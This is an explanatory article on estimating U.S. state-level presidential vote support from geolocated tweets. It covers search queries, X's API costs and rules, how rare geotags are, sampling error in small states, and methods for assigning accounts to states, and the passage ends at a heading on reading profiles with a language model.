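# Estimating state-level candidate support from located tweets, and how reliable the forecasts are

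## State-level calls and the steps from a tweet to a call

Since about 2010, researchers have tried to use tweets, the posts on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023), to estimate how each U.S. state will vote for president. Many tweets are public, all are timestamped, and some can be located, meaning that a researcher can work out the state where the author lives. If enough located tweets reveal which candidate their authors favour, the researcher can estimate each candidate's support in each state. The researcher then uses that estimate to make a state call, which is a prediction of which candidate will win the state. A full set of state calls is a forecast of the election.

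### Why a presidential forecast needs states

Voters in each US state choose electors, who then elect the president, so the national vote count does not decide the result. A state has one elector for each of its two senators and each of its seats in the House of Representatives. The District of Columbia has three. The National Archives' *Distribution of Electoral Votes* gives a total of 538, of which a candidate needs 270 to win. For 2024 and 2028, the states range from 3 electoral votes to California's 54.

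Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia use the winner-take-all rule, giving all their electors to the winner of the statewide vote, however narrow the win. Maine and Nebraska give two electors to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. Maine has two districts and Nebraska three, so a complete forecast takes 56 calls: fifty states, the District of Columbia and five districts. The districts can split a state's electoral votes. In both 2020 and 2024 the Republican took one of Maine's four votes and the Democrat one of Nebraska's five, as Axios reported in *Maine Dems plot response if Nebraska GOP tweaks Electoral College votes* (2026). To make the district calls, a researcher has to locate tweet authors more precisely than by state.

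States can change these rules. A bill to bring winner-take-all back to Nebraska failed to get past its first round of debate, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Electoral winner-take-all proposal stalls on first round*. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact would be a much larger change. Its member states promise to give their electors to the winner of the national vote once they together hold 270 electoral votes. The group behind it, National Popular Vote (2026), counts 18 states and the District of Columbia as members, with 222 votes, and hopes to get the remaining 48 from among five states where Democrats won full control in November 2026. A good national estimate is not enough to name the winner at present, but it would be if the compact took effect.

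The election of 2016 is the clearest recent case. National polls put Hillary Clinton, the Democrat, about 3.2 percentage points ahead of Donald Trump, the Republican, and she won the national vote by 2.1. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, an inquiry for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, rank those polls among the most accurate since 1936. Yet Trump carried states worth 306 electoral votes to Clinton's 232. (The electors' own ballots came out at 304 to 227 in the National Archives' *2016 Electoral College Results*, because seven electors voted for other people.)

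Three states decided the 2016 presidential election. Official figures in the Federal Election Commission's *2016 Electoral Vote Distribution* show that Trump's margin, his share of the vote minus Clinton's, was 0.23 percentage points in Michigan, 0.72 in Pennsylvania and 0.77 in Wisconsin. His combined lead was 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million. The three states had 46 electoral votes, and with them Clinton would have had 278. State polls had shown her narrowly ahead in all three. The Congressional Research Service's *The Electoral College* (2026) lists only four elections in which the winner of the national vote lost the presidency: 1876, 1888, 2000 and 2016. In most years, then, a forecaster could get the winner right from the national vote alone. The years in which this fails are close ones, when people most want a forecast and state estimates must be very precise. In 2016, an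 estimate of Michigan's margin that was off by a quarter of a point in Clinton's favor would have produced a wrong call.

### What tweets seemed to offer

State polls are the usual way to estimate a state's margin, but they have long been the weak part of election polling. Beauchamp (2014), in *Predicting, Extrapolating and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter*, describes them as sparse, irregularly timed and absent from uncompetitive states. Cost is much of the reason. A telephone poll of a thousand people easily costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*. At twenty thousand dollars each, one poll in every state and the District of Columbia would cost about a million dollars. Kennedy and colleagues call many state polls under-budgeted. They found that many in 2016 did not correct for having too many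 college graduates in their samples, which inflated their estimates of Clinton's support.

Even a well-made poll can be too imprecise to call a close state. In a two-way race near 50–50, the margin estimated from a random sample of *n* voters has a standard error (the typical error from chance alone) of about 100/√*n* percentage points, or 3.2 points for a thousand respondents. Reducing the standard error to the size of Trump's margin would take about 17,000 respondents in Wisconsin and about 190,000 in Michigan. Real polls have larger errors than the formula gives because chance is only one source of error. Good Morning America reported an average error on the margin of 5.1 points for general-election polls since 1998, counting only polls from the last three weeks of races for president, senator and governor.

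Tweets looked like an attractive alternative. O'Connor and colleagues collected a billion of them from 2008 and 2009, at a rate that reached 7 million a day. Gayo-Avello (2013), reviewing the early work, attributed their appeal to short texts, a single dominant service, and a public interface through which a program could request the data. Tweets also carry dates, so they can be used to track late changes in support. Kennedy and colleagues estimate that about 13 percent of Wisconsin's voters in 2016 chose their candidate in the final week, and that this group favored Trump by nearly 30 points. These voters alone added almost four points to his margin in a state he won by less than one. A poll that finished a week before the vote could not have caught this shift, but a running count of tweets might have.

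Polls are scarcest where forecasters need them least, which weakens the argument from scarcity. Pollsters concentrate on swing states, those that either party could plausibly win. National Popular Vote's *Almost All (93%) of 2024 Presidential Campaign Is Concentrated on 7 States* counted 95 electoral votes in the seven swing states and two contested congressional districts of 2024, and treated the other 443 as settled. Tweets from Wyoming could fill a gap in the polling but add little to a forecast of who will win the state. Sparse polling can still matter in states that seem safe, since Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin voted Republican in 2016 after voting Democratic in the previous six presidential elections.

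### The claims of 2010 and the turn to states

Two papers from 2010 started this line of work. Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, collected 104,003 tweets that named German parties or leading politicians in the weeks before the federal election of September 2009. They compared six parties' shares of the mentions with their shares of the vote and found an average difference of 1.65 percentage points, close to the error of the polls. Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011) soon disputed this finding in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*. O'Connor and colleagues (2010) measured tone instead of volume. For each day, they divided the number of tweets that contained "obama" and a positive word by the number that contained "obama" and a negative word, then averaged the ratio over a window of days. In 2009 this ratio had a correlation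 of 72.5 percent with Obama's job approval in Gallup's polls. Many people remember the paper as evidence that tweets track elections, but the ratio's correlation with the 2008 election polls was −8 percent, or effectively none. Counting tweets worked better for those polls, but the number that mentioned John McCain, Obama's opponent, puzzlingly rose and fell with *Obama's* support (74 percent).

Neither team estimated anything below the national level, and O'Connor and colleagues made no systematic attempt to find out where their users lived. A few researchers soon tried smaller areas. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, lists two such studies. His own earlier study used tweets located by county to estimate the 2008 presidential vote in several states, with an average error of 13.1 points. Metaxas and colleagues studied six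 state races of 2010, using any tweet that named a candidate, wherever it came from. State-level work on the 2012 presidential election was larger in scale. Beauchamp combined 1,200 state polls from that campaign with more than 100 million political tweets from known states, to predict the polls and extend them to states that had none. Jahanbakhsh and Moon (2014), in *The Predictive Power of Social Media*, tried to predict the vote itself, using tweets that carried coordinates.

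### Six steps, and an error for each

Gayo-Avello's review also gives a scheme for describing any such method, from the choice of dates to the comparison with the result. The work has six steps if locating the accounts is counted separately.

1. Collect. The researcher requests tweets that contain certain words, usually the candidates' names, between two dates. *Collection error* arises when the words or dates bring in the wrong tweets or miss the right ones. Small choices can matter a great deal. O'Connor and colleagues found a correlation of 73 percent between Gallup's index of economic confidence and the tone of tweets containing "jobs". For "job" it was 10 percent, and for "economy" 7.

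2. Place. The researcher assigns each account to the state where its owner seems to live. An assignment to the wrong state is a *placement error*. Many accounts offer no usable clue and drop out, and the share of accounts or tweets that a method manages to place at all is its coverage. Low coverage costs more than numbers, since people who reveal where they are may differ politically from people who do not.

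3. Read stance. Stance is the candidate whom a text or its author favours. It differs from sentiment, which is whether the tone is positive or negative: someone who writes "so sad that Romney lost" is negative in tone and on Romney's side. *Stance error* is a misreading of the author's preference. Word lists are prone to cruder mistakes as well. The one that O'Connor's team used listed "will", as in willpower, among its positive words, and so thousands of tweets in the future tense came out as cheerful.

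4. Correct for who posts. People on Twitter are not a random sample of voters, and some of them post far more than others. In the German data of Tumasjan and colleagues, 4 percent of users wrote more than 40 percent of the tweets. A researcher can count each account once, and can weight estimates for groups (by age and sex, say) by each group's known size in the state, which is post-stratification. Whatever imbalance survives is *representation error*.

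5. Call. The researcher names the candidate with the higher estimated support. A *wrong call* follows when the total error from the earlier steps exceeds the true margin and points the wrong way. A miss of four points does no damage in Wyoming, which Trump won by 46 points in 2016, and in Michigan it can reverse the call.

6. Score. After the election the researcher compares the calls with the results. The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of state calls that proved right. *Scoring error* is a judgement that flatters the method, for instance by giving it credit for states that nobody doubted.

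How much these errors matter depends on whether they cancel out. O'Connor and colleagues defended their crude word list on the ground that they wanted only the aggregate, and that with enough tweets, mistakes in one direction would offset mistakes in the other. In a footnote, they made an exception for mistakes correlated with something relevant to opinion, as when one group of people writes in a dialect that the software handles badly. The exception matters more than the defence, because ten times as many tweets would cut random error to about a third, by the same square-root rule that applies to polls, but would not reduce a bias towards one candidate.

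The order of the steps also matters, because a later step cannot easily correct an earlier step's errors. If a method places a New Yorker in Pennsylvania, the weighting in step 4 will treat that person as a Pennsylvanian of a certain age and sex, and may give the account extra weight if the Pennsylvania sample has too few such people.

### Where people post and where they vote

Researchers place a tweet in a state mainly by using its geotag or the user's profile location. A geotag is location data attached to a single tweet, either exact coordinates or a named place. A profile location is free text that users write in their account description, and it can be anything from "Columbus, Ohio" to "Texas born, Chicago now" to a joke.

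A geotag records where a user was when they tweeted, but a state-level forecast needs the state where they vote. Jahanbakhsh and Moon, for example, recorded the latitude and longitude from which each user posted. In such data, a commuter who lives in New Jersey and tweets from an office in Manhattan will look like a New Yorker, and a family on holiday in Las Vegas will look like Nevadans. Profile locations are a better guide to where users live, but they depend on what users choose to write and whether they change it when they move. A student from Ohio at a university in Michigan could truthfully enter either state, and might vote in either.

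Gayo-Avello regarded any filter by location as a compromise. It excludes people who comment on a campaign from elsewhere and cannot vote in it, but it also excludes voters who give no valid location and emigrants who still have the right to vote. Only two of the studies in his 2012 review had applied such a filter. Even a method that places every account in the correct state will include the opinions of people who will not vote, such as teenagers, foreign residents and people who stay at home on election day.

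## Collecting the tweets and counting those that carry a location

Researchers collect tweets through X's API, an interface that lets programs request data. Each request is a query made of words joined by "and" or "or", with optional filters such as date or location. X sends back matching tweets, up to a number that the researcher sets or can afford. Because of that limit, the wording of a query can determine a study's result.

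### Choosing the search terms

Suppose that 100,000 tweets in one week each name a single presidential candidate: 55,000 name the Republican, 43,000 the Democrat and 2,000 the Green. A researcher with money for 3,000 tweets runs a separate query for each candidate and stops each one at 1,000. A third of the sample then names the Green, compared with 2% of all the tweets, and the Republican and the Democrat are tied. A single query for all three names, joined by "or", would roughly preserve the original shares, returning about 1,650 tweets for the Republican, 1,290 for the Democrat and 60 for the Green.

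*PoSSUM*, a protocol for polling X users with a large language model (Cerina, 2025), used a joint query because separate queries for each candidate over-sample that candidate's supporters and so inflate the smaller parties. Separate queries are an easy way to find supporters of a minor party, but the researcher must then correct for the unequal sampling.

The search terms also need care. "Harris" matches tweets about Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, but also tweets about Harris County, Texas, which would inflate the count in that state only. A stricter query avoids such false matches but misses more relevant tweets. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) collected tweets about the 2024 election by requiring both "election" and "2024", which excluded tweets that said only that the writer was voting for Trump. They also split their allowance into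 about four collections a day. Spreading out the collections matters for state estimates because a query that runs only at breakfast time in New York will find few people awake in California.

A query about politics finds people who like talking about politics. Cerina notes that they are also much more likely to vote than the general population, so the query works as a crude turnout filter, but it misses people who vote without tweeting about politics. To reach them, Cerina used half of the allowance to collect tweets about whatever topics were trending in the United States, and then read those users' other tweets for signs of their politics.

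Researchers can also filter by location in the query. X gives examples of queries that return only geotagged tweets, or only those from a chosen country. X's *Building search queries* explains that these filters skip retweets because the place belongs to the original tweet. A geotagged sample therefore leaves out people who take part in a campaign mainly by retweeting.

### Counting people instead of posts

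Many accounts do not belong to a person. The top five verified accounts in Wang and colleagues' data were three news outlets (Reuters, Newsmax and the Washington Times) and two chatbots (Grok and Perplexity).

One simple filter uses the name of the app that sent each tweet, which Twitter supplied with the text. *Geospatial analysis of toponyms in geotagged social media posts* (2024) started from 395 million geotagged tweets and kept only those from official or general-purpose mobile apps, which removed 29.87 percent. Two-thirds of the discarded tweets came from check-in services such as Foursquare, where users announce which bar or airport they are in, and the rest included tweets from bots that send weather and traffic alerts. Job advertisements are another problem. Kruspe, Häberle and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Twitter geolocations*, found that a U.S. recruiting service was the third-largest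 outside source of tweets in their sample, and its posts generally included a city.

Some automated accounts do not inflate the geotagged sample, though. Huang and Carley (2019), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter*, counted 916 million tweets from a single bot service, about 2 percent of everything they collected, and none of them had a geotag. A geotag filter would have removed them all, but a researcher who used profile locations could have kept some.

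The app's name does not help identify a campaign office whose staff tweet from their phones, so the profile itself has to be read. Cerina used a language model to read profiles and screen out accounts that were not persons, persons outside the population of interest, and types of user the sample already had too many of. A model can judge many profiles quickly, but it cannot check a voter's age or citizenship if the profile does not show them.

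Repeat posters are easier to deal with because the researcher can group the tweets by account and read one stance from each group. The average number of tweets per account is often small. Wang and colleagues had 97,696 tweets from 58,824 accounts, or fewer than two each. *From Pro, Anti to Informative and Hesitant* (2024) describes 2.8 million geotagged tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from 650,173 accounts, or about four each. But these averages don't show the few people who post all day, and in a small state one of them can dominate the sample.

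### Foreign accounts and the country label

Until late 2025, researchers had little information for screening out foreigners except what users wrote about themselves. *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024) looked up each profile location in a map database and, where that failed, searched the profile for a national flag emoji, ignoring users who displayed several flags. This method works for honest users but cannot exclude a foreigner who writes "Ohio" as their location.

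X now publishes a check on such claims. On November 21, 2025, it began rolling out an "About this account" panel that shows the country where an account is based, the date it joined and its username changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025). X infers the country from the IP addresses the account has used over time. Users can choose to show a broader region instead, such as South Asia. The label is no more specific than a country, so forecasters can use it to exclude accounts from a U.S. sample but not to assign them to states. It lists Puerto Rico separately from the United States, which is useful for forecasting because Puerto Rico has no electoral votes.

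The label's accuracy is unknown. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, put it at "nearly 99.9%", according to *'Based in Russia'* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), and at 99.99 percent after an update, according to Fortune (2025). Nobody outside the company could verify either number. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien saw the label on the account of their employer, Euronews, change from the United States to France within days. Social Media Today reported that Bier blamed early errors on an outdated method of estimating locations. A deeper problem is that a virtual private network (VPN) can route a user's traffic through another country. Huo (2025) reported for NPR that X warns on some profiles that the location may be wrong for this reason, but a forecaster still has to decide whether to keep those accounts. Dropping them excludes Americans who value their privacy, while keeping them admits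 foreigners whose VPN gives them an American address.

Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, used the label to study who had been claiming to be American. They drew 261,250 accounts from datasets that predated the change, all with profiles that gave a U.S. location and showed an interest in U.S. politics. Of these, they compared 4,100 eligible accounts that X placed elsewhere, most often in Nigeria, Canada or Britain, with 4,100 that X placed in the United States. The foreign-based accounts posted more about cryptocurrency and shared more scams and misleading claims, but they did not lean further left or right.

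That last finding is mildly reassuring for a national estimate but less so for a state estimate. If accounts falsely claiming to be in Wyoming had the politics of the average American account, they would make the state look closer than it is. The size of this effect is unknown, because Chuai and colleagues built their sample for comparison and say that it cannot be used to estimate how common such accounts are. Some of the 4,100 may also belong to Americans who moved abroad, many of whom can still vote.

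The label has also changed how much some accounts post. In the fourteen weeks after it appeared, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1 percent less than they would have without it, judging by the comparison group. Accounts that X placed in Africa cut back by 29.2 percent and those in Asia by 24.4 percent, while those in Europe hardly changed. Anyone who tunes a method on tweets from 2024 will therefore be applying it to a somewhat different mix of accounts in 2028.

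### What X charges and what it forbids

Before 2023, qualifying academics could retrieve up to 10 million tweets a month, according to *Detecting Linguistic Diversity on Social Media* (2025), but X has since ended that access. During the 2024 campaign, Cerina paid $100 for every 10,000 tweets. Wang and colleagues had a similar plan that allowed them 10,000 tweets a month at first and 15,000 later. By early 2026, users had to choose between plans at $200 and $5,000 a month. X then replaced these plans with payment per use, as Duong reported in April in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026). Commercial users still need a separate Enterprise contract.

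X charges half a cent per tweet and one cent per user profile, according to its July 2026 price list. Without an Enterprise contract, buyers can read at most 3 million tweets a month, according to X's pricing page in late November 2026. Ten million tweets would therefore cost $50,000 and take four monthly billing periods, so a researcher who wanted them before a November election would have to start in the summer. At four tweets per account, the profiles of the accounts that posted them would add $25,000.

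Geotagged tweets are far cheaper to collect because X charges only for the tweets it returns. If a location filter picks out 43,000 of those 10 million tweets, they cost $215. Ordinary buyers can't make the same saving with profile locations, because they have to buy all the tweets before they can work out the places from the profiles. Twitter used to convert profile locations to standard place names, but Kruspe and colleagues noted in 2021 that only Enterprise customers could get the results.

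The rules may be a bigger obstacle than the price. X's *Restricted Use Cases* forbids developers to infer a user's political affiliation or beliefs, or to store such an inference. X's developer guidelines specify that this includes party, beliefs and voting. Both pages make an exception for aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as usernames or account numbers, although the guidelines say only that X "may" allow it for research. Counting favorable tweets by state and keeping only the totals fits the exception well, but deciding which candidate each account supports is, on a plain reading, prohibited. Counting people instead of posts requires that step, as well as some way to recognize when tweets come from the same account.

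X's *Developer Policy* also bars developers from storing or aggregating location data apart from the tweet that contained it, and requires them to delete a geotag if the user removes it. It allows maps of aggregate activity, such as the number of people in a city who use a hashtag. State totals seem similar to this, but a file that lists accounts with their home states seems closer to what X wants to prevent.

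X's rules also make a forecast harder to check afterwards. Researchers may publish only the identification numbers of the tweets they collected, so a second team must buy the text again at full price and cannot get tweets that users have since deleted. X permanently bans those who scrape, which means collecting pages with software instead of through the API. It also restricts the use of its data to train models other than its own Grok. The guidelines' wording is broad enough to cover a small program that sorts tweets by candidate, but *Restricted Use Cases* mentions only foundation and frontier models, so anyone planning such a project would be safer getting X's answer in writing.

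### From coordinates to place names

The named place in a geotag may be a country, a state or province, a city, a neighborhood or a single venue. Most people choose a city, which accounted for 83.3 percent of the place tags that Huang and Carley examined. Only about 4 percent of the tags named just a country, so nearly every American place tag is precise enough to identify a state.

Twitter moved users away from exact coordinates in stages. In April 2015 it made a named place the default for users who added a location, and they had to choose separately to add coordinates. On June 18, 2019, it announced that it would remove precise geotagging from ordinary tweets, saying few people used it. Some tweets still carried coordinates after that, probably because some people kept using old versions of the app, but Kruspe and colleagues found a steady decline over the next two years.

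The remaining coordinates came largely from other services, especially Instagram, whose users can post to Twitter at the same time. Instagram users pick a location from a worldwide list, and the tweet then carries a fixed point for that location. The coordinates therefore don't necessarily show where the user was, as many researchers assumed. Twitter's own place tag is a better guide because Twitter offered only places within about 200 meters of the user.

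This problem existed before 2019. In Huang and Carley's data, Instagram and Foursquare supplied nearly half of all tweets with coordinates. Early studies treated coordinates as the position of a user's phone, but some of them were places the user had picked from a menu. If someone at home in Brooklyn posts last month's holiday pictures with the tag "Nashville", the tweet is mapped to Tennessee.

The loss of exact coordinates matters little for state forecasts. Kruspe and colleagues observe that election results are available only for areas, so forecasters can't use a location more precise than a city. The exceptions are the congressional districts of Maine and Nebraska, where a city name may not be enough to identify the district.

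### How many tweets have a location

Huang and Carley made the largest count. They drew about 20 million users from Twitter's random sample of live tweets and downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each, 41 billion in all. Of these, 2.31 percent had a geotag. *Detecting Linguistic Diversity on Social Media* reports that Sloan and colleagues had earlier found 0.85 percent. Kruspe and colleagues took a week of tweets from Twitter's 1 percent sample in August 2021.

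| What was counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with any geotag, early 2010s | 0.85% of 113 million | Sloan and colleagues, in *Detecting Linguistic Diversity on Social Media* |
| Tweets with any geotag, up to 2019 | 2.31% of 41 billion | Huang and Carley |
| – with exact coordinates | 0.55% | Huang and Carley |
| – with a named place only | 1.76% | Huang and Carley |
| Tweets with any geotag, August 2021 | 0.06%, or 1–2% (see below) | Kruspe and colleagues |
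| Users with at least one geotag in their recent tweets, up to 2019 | 24.4% of 20 million | Huang and Carley |
| Users whose profile names a recognizable place, up to 2019 | 41.2% of 20 million | Huang and Carley |
| Users with a location in their profile, 2021 | 30–40% | Twitter, in Kruspe and colleagues |

The figures for 2021 are inconsistent. Kruspe and colleagues write that about 0.06 percent of the tweets had a geotag, but elsewhere that the share is generally 1 to 2 percent. They also say that tweets mentioning a place in their text, 6 percent of the sample, were about thirty times as numerous as the geotagged ones, which implies 0.2 percent. They put the share with coordinates before 2019 at 0.01 to 0.05 percent, at least ten times lower than Huang and Carley found. One team collected whole timelines and the other a stream of single tweets, but that difference alone seems unlikely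 to explain so wide a gap. The safest conclusion is that between a small fraction of a percent and a little over 2 percent of tweets have a geotag, and that researchers should measure the share in their own collection.

We found no count of located tweets made after the 2023 limits on data access. Wang and colleagues, whose tweets run to July 2025, state that fewer than 1 percent have a place tag and fewer than 0.1 percent have coordinates, but they cite these numbers from earlier work. Harvard University's archive of geotagged tweets, the best known, holds 7.4 billion tweets and stops in June 2023, according to *Global Public Sentiment on Decentralized Finance* (2024). Any current share quoted for X is therefore based on how people used Twitter several years ago.

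Profile locations cover many more tweets. They helped to place more than a third of the 15.8 million tweets in a climate dataset that *Twitter climate discourse as a signal of pro-environmental behaviors* (2026) describes. In Huang and Carley's data, 38.6 percent of users left the field empty, and about 20 percent entered something that a place-name database could not recognize, such as "in your heart". The remaining 41.2 percent named a real place somewhere in the world. State forecasts need profiles that name a state, but the 41.2 percent includes entries such as "USA", and Huang and Carley did not count the profiles that name a state separately. The share among American users could be higher or lower than 41.2 percent.

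Place names are common in the text of tweets, but they show where the subject is rather than where the author is. People all over the country write about Pennsylvania in October of an election year, so a forecaster who assigned those tweets to Pennsylvania would be measuring national opinion about the state's race.

### How users who geotag differ from the rest

Huang and Carley's study gives good reason to think that geotagging is not random, so a geotagged sample may be biased as well as small. Fewer than 3 percent of users who wrote mainly in Korean had ever geotagged a tweet in the data, against more than 40 percent of those who wrote mainly in Indonesian. The figure was higher for Spanish users (33 percent) than for English users (30 percent), but a smaller share of Spanish tweets had a geotag (2.60 percent, against 2.96 percent of English tweets). A correction for language in, say,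 Arizona would therefore depend on whether the researcher was counting users or tweets.

People who tweeted mainly from an iPhone were also more likely to have used a geotag than those on Android, about 29 percent compared with 24 percent. If iPhone and Android owners vote differently, an estimate from geotagged tweets will give too much weight to iPhone owners' preferences.

Users who reveal their location in one way are more likely to reveal it in another. A third of users with a recognizable place in their profile had also geotagged a tweet, compared with 16 percent of those who left the field empty. Combining the two kinds of location therefore adds fewer new people than the separate totals suggest. A program trained on geotagging users to guess where everyone else lives is also trained on people who are unusually willing to share their location. Their followers geotag more too, with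 an average of 37 percent doing so, compared with 23 percent of other users' followers.

None of this shows a partisan difference. Huang and Carley studied users worldwide without asking how they voted, and they list political sensitivities among the traits that still need study. Sloan and Morgan (2015) had studied the demographics of people who geotag, but Huang and Carley object that that study used only a 1 percent feed and so missed most of each user's posts.

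At least one study suggests that politics can directly affect whether people share their location. Kruspe and colleagues cite Hobbs and Lajevardi (2018) on how safety concerns influenced location sharing by Arab and Muslim Americans. If a campaign frightens a group of voters into switching off their geotags, that group will disappear from the sample just as its opinion is changing, and a researcher could easily mistake the gap for a shift in support. Checking the daily volume of geotagged tweets would not reveal the problem. *From Pro, Anti to Informative and Hesitant* cites a comparison in which that volume closely followed the daily pattern of all tweets, but people who geotag can post on the same days as everyone else and still hold different views.

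### How few tweets a small state leaves

Of 10 million tweets that name a candidate, 43,000 would have a geotag if the share were 0.43 percent, which is between the lowest and highest estimates above. If all of those came from the United States and each state contributed in proportion to its population, Wyoming, with 0.17 percent of the country's people, would supply about 75.

By the same square-root rule as for polls, the 95 percent sampling error on a candidate's share is 1.96 × 50/√75, or about 11 points either way. The error on the margin is twice as large, about 23 points, because each point one candidate gains comes from the other.

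That matters little in a safe state like Wyoming, but swing states need more precision. After the location filter, ten million tweets would leave about 1,280 from Michigan, barely more than the sample in one ordinary state poll, for an error of 5.5 points on the margin. Wisconsin would have about 750, for an error of 7 points. Trump won both states by less than a point in 2016.

And these are tweets, not people. Imagine that one enthusiast in Cheyenne wrote 30 of Wyoming's 75 and that 45 other users wrote one each. If an account's tweets all favor the same candidate, the sample is worth only as many independent people as this formula gives, where *w* is the number of tweets from each account:

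*n*(effective) = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 75² / (30² + 45) ≈ 6

Counting all 75 tweets from Wyoming gives a sampling error of about 40 points on a candidate's share, and the estimate is little more than one person's opinion. Counting each account once discards 29 tweets but leaves 46 people and reduces the error to 14 points.

Using profile locations gives a much larger sample. If 41.2 percent of the 10 million tweets came from accounts with a usable profile location, Wyoming would have about 7,100 tweets. At four tweets per account, these would come from nearly 1,800 people, giving an error of 2.3 points on a candidate's share. At X's 2026 prices, the tweets and profiles for the larger sample would cost about $75,000, compared with $215 for the geotagged tweets alone.

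## Assigning an account to a state

After collecting the tweets, a forecaster has to decide which state each author lives in. The evidence ranges from coordinates attached to a tweet to the locations of the author's friends. Direct evidence is scarce, and less direct evidence places more accounts but tends to get more of them wrong. Published accuracy figures are often for countries or in kilometers, so they don't show how often the state is right. An error of 60 kilometers can place a Philadelphia user in New Jersey or Delaware, while a Denver user would still be placed in Colorado.

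### Coordinates and state borders

The reliable way to assign a pair of coordinates to a state is to test them against a map of state boundaries. The map stores each state as a polygon, a closed outline of many short lines. A program draws a straight line from the tweet's position to a point far outside the state and counts how many times the line crosses the outline. If the number is odd, the position is inside the state. The result is correct except right beside a border, where the outline on a coarse map can differ from the true boundary.

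A tempting shortcut is to store one point for each state and assign every tweet to the nearest point. This fails because state borders do not run halfway between such points. If the points are the states' geographic centers, three large cities end up in the wrong state:

| City | Nearest state center | Center of its own state |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | New Jersey, about 35 miles | Pennsylvania, about 150 miles |
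| New York City | New Jersey, about 60 miles | New York, about 170 miles |
| El Paso | New Mexico, about 190 miles | Texas, about 430 miles |

Assigning accounts by the nearest state capital would not help. Philadelphia and New York City are both closer to Trenton than to their own state capitals, and El Paso is closer to Santa Fe than to Austin.

For their 2012 forecast, Jahanbakhsh and Moon assigned each geotagged tweet to the state with the nearest stored point. They stored "all 50 states' latitudes/longitudes" but do not specify which point they used for each state. The points were probably neither centers nor capitals, because either choice would have assigned New York City to New Jersey. New York State would then have been unlikely to reach the 6,102 tweets they processed for it, four-fifths of California's 7,656. The point for New York may have been in the city itself. Using any single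 point per state still puts some border cities in the wrong state, and the paper does not give enough detail to identify them. The results also include 647 tweets for the District of Columbia. If the search had a point there, it probably also collected tweets from the Virginia suburbs, which are more than 100 miles from the center of Virginia.

### Place tags

A place tag's name usually includes the state, so identifying the state takes no geometry. *From Social Media to Ballot Box* (Khan, Boudjellal and colleagues, 2023), a study of the 2020 election, lists what Twitter supplied with each tag: a short name ("Manhattan"), a full name ("Manhattan, NY"), a country code and a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the place. The full name is the safest of these because a bounding box around a border city can cover parts of two states.

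Because location tags are rare and may not show where a user lives, researchers usually combine them with other information. Carmen, a program for locating tweets, uses coordinates, place tags and user profiles. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) describes using Carmen to assign home states to 805,382 U.S. users with nearly 10 million tweets, and reports that manual checks supported the assignments.

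### Matching profile text to a list of places

Profile locations cover far more accounts. The simplest method is a dictionary that maps each way of writing a place to a state. Khan and colleagues used one that assigned both "NY, USA" and "New York" to New York.

Careless matching assigns accounts to the wrong state. A program that accepts two-letter state codes in lower case will assign "in your heart" to Indiana. One that searches for state names inside longer strings will find Kansas in "Arkansas" and Virginia in "West Virginia".

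A shorter list of place names can work better than a longer one. Jurgens, Finnethy and colleagues (2015), in *Geolocation Prediction in Twitter Using Social Networks*, compared several lists, including one with 7.6 million names and one with 12,324, built from the places where people tweeted most. The short list matched slightly more profiles (527,638 against 515,653) and generally led to better predictions. It contained few ambiguous names, and those few already referred to the city that most tweets came from.

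Another safeguard is to query two map services and keep only the locations on which they agree. *Regional and Temporal Patterns of Partisan Polarization during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) places 757,601 U.S. users this way. The two services had to return positions within one degree of each other, but a degree of latitude is about 69 miles, so they could still put a user in different states. The number of users per state had a correlation of 0.98 with census population. This suggests that the sample was balanced across states, but it is weak evidence that users were placed in the right state. California has so many more people than Wyoming that the correlation would stay high even if a good share of users were misplaced.

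Early tests of profile matching gave modest results. In an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, Leetaru and colleagues reported that a simple list of major cities could place more than a third of all tweets, with high accuracy when checked against GPS positions. *Where in the World are You?* (2013) describes a test of Yahoo's and Google's map services on the profiles of 1,000 users from each of several places. With blank profiles counted as failures, Yahoo's service placed 45.0 percent of users correctly and Google's placed 45.8 percent.

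Methods for locating users make mistakes even in recognizing which profiles are American, and identifying the correct state can only be harder. *Where on Earth Do Users Say They Are?* (2024) compares an updated version of Carmen with two newer methods that use a language model to match text to places. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. For identifying users in the United States, Carmen scored 0.73 and the newer methods scored 0.77 and 0.84.

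Some profile texts defeat any list:

| Profile text | Possible meanings | What a simple list does | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Washington" | The state or the capital | Always picks the same one | Posting hours, since the state is three hours behind |
| "Kansas City" | The city in Missouri or the one in Kansas | Picks the larger, in Missouri | A named suburb or a geotag |
| "NYC / LA" | Either city, or a life in both | Takes the first name or drops the account | Several geotags over time |
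| "Mars" | A joke, or Mars, Pennsylvania | Picks Pennsylvania if it includes small towns | The rest of the profile |

An account that gives its location only as "Kansas City" could belong to Missouri or Kansas. At the 2020 census, the city in Missouri had about 508,000 people and the one in Kansas about 157,000. The usual tie-breaking rule chooses the larger city, which is right for about three in four residents but assigns all the Kansans to Missouri. A forecaster could instead count each such account as 0.76 of a Missourian and 0.24 of a Kansan. This gets the totals about right if residents of both cities are equally likely to tweet and to leave out the state.

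Joke entries are fairly common. *GeoCoV19* (2020), which describes a large collection of located tweets about COVID-19, gives "Mars", "Earth" and "home" as examples. An account that lists "Earth" could be wrongly assigned to Texas, which has a town of that name.

### Reading profiles with a language model

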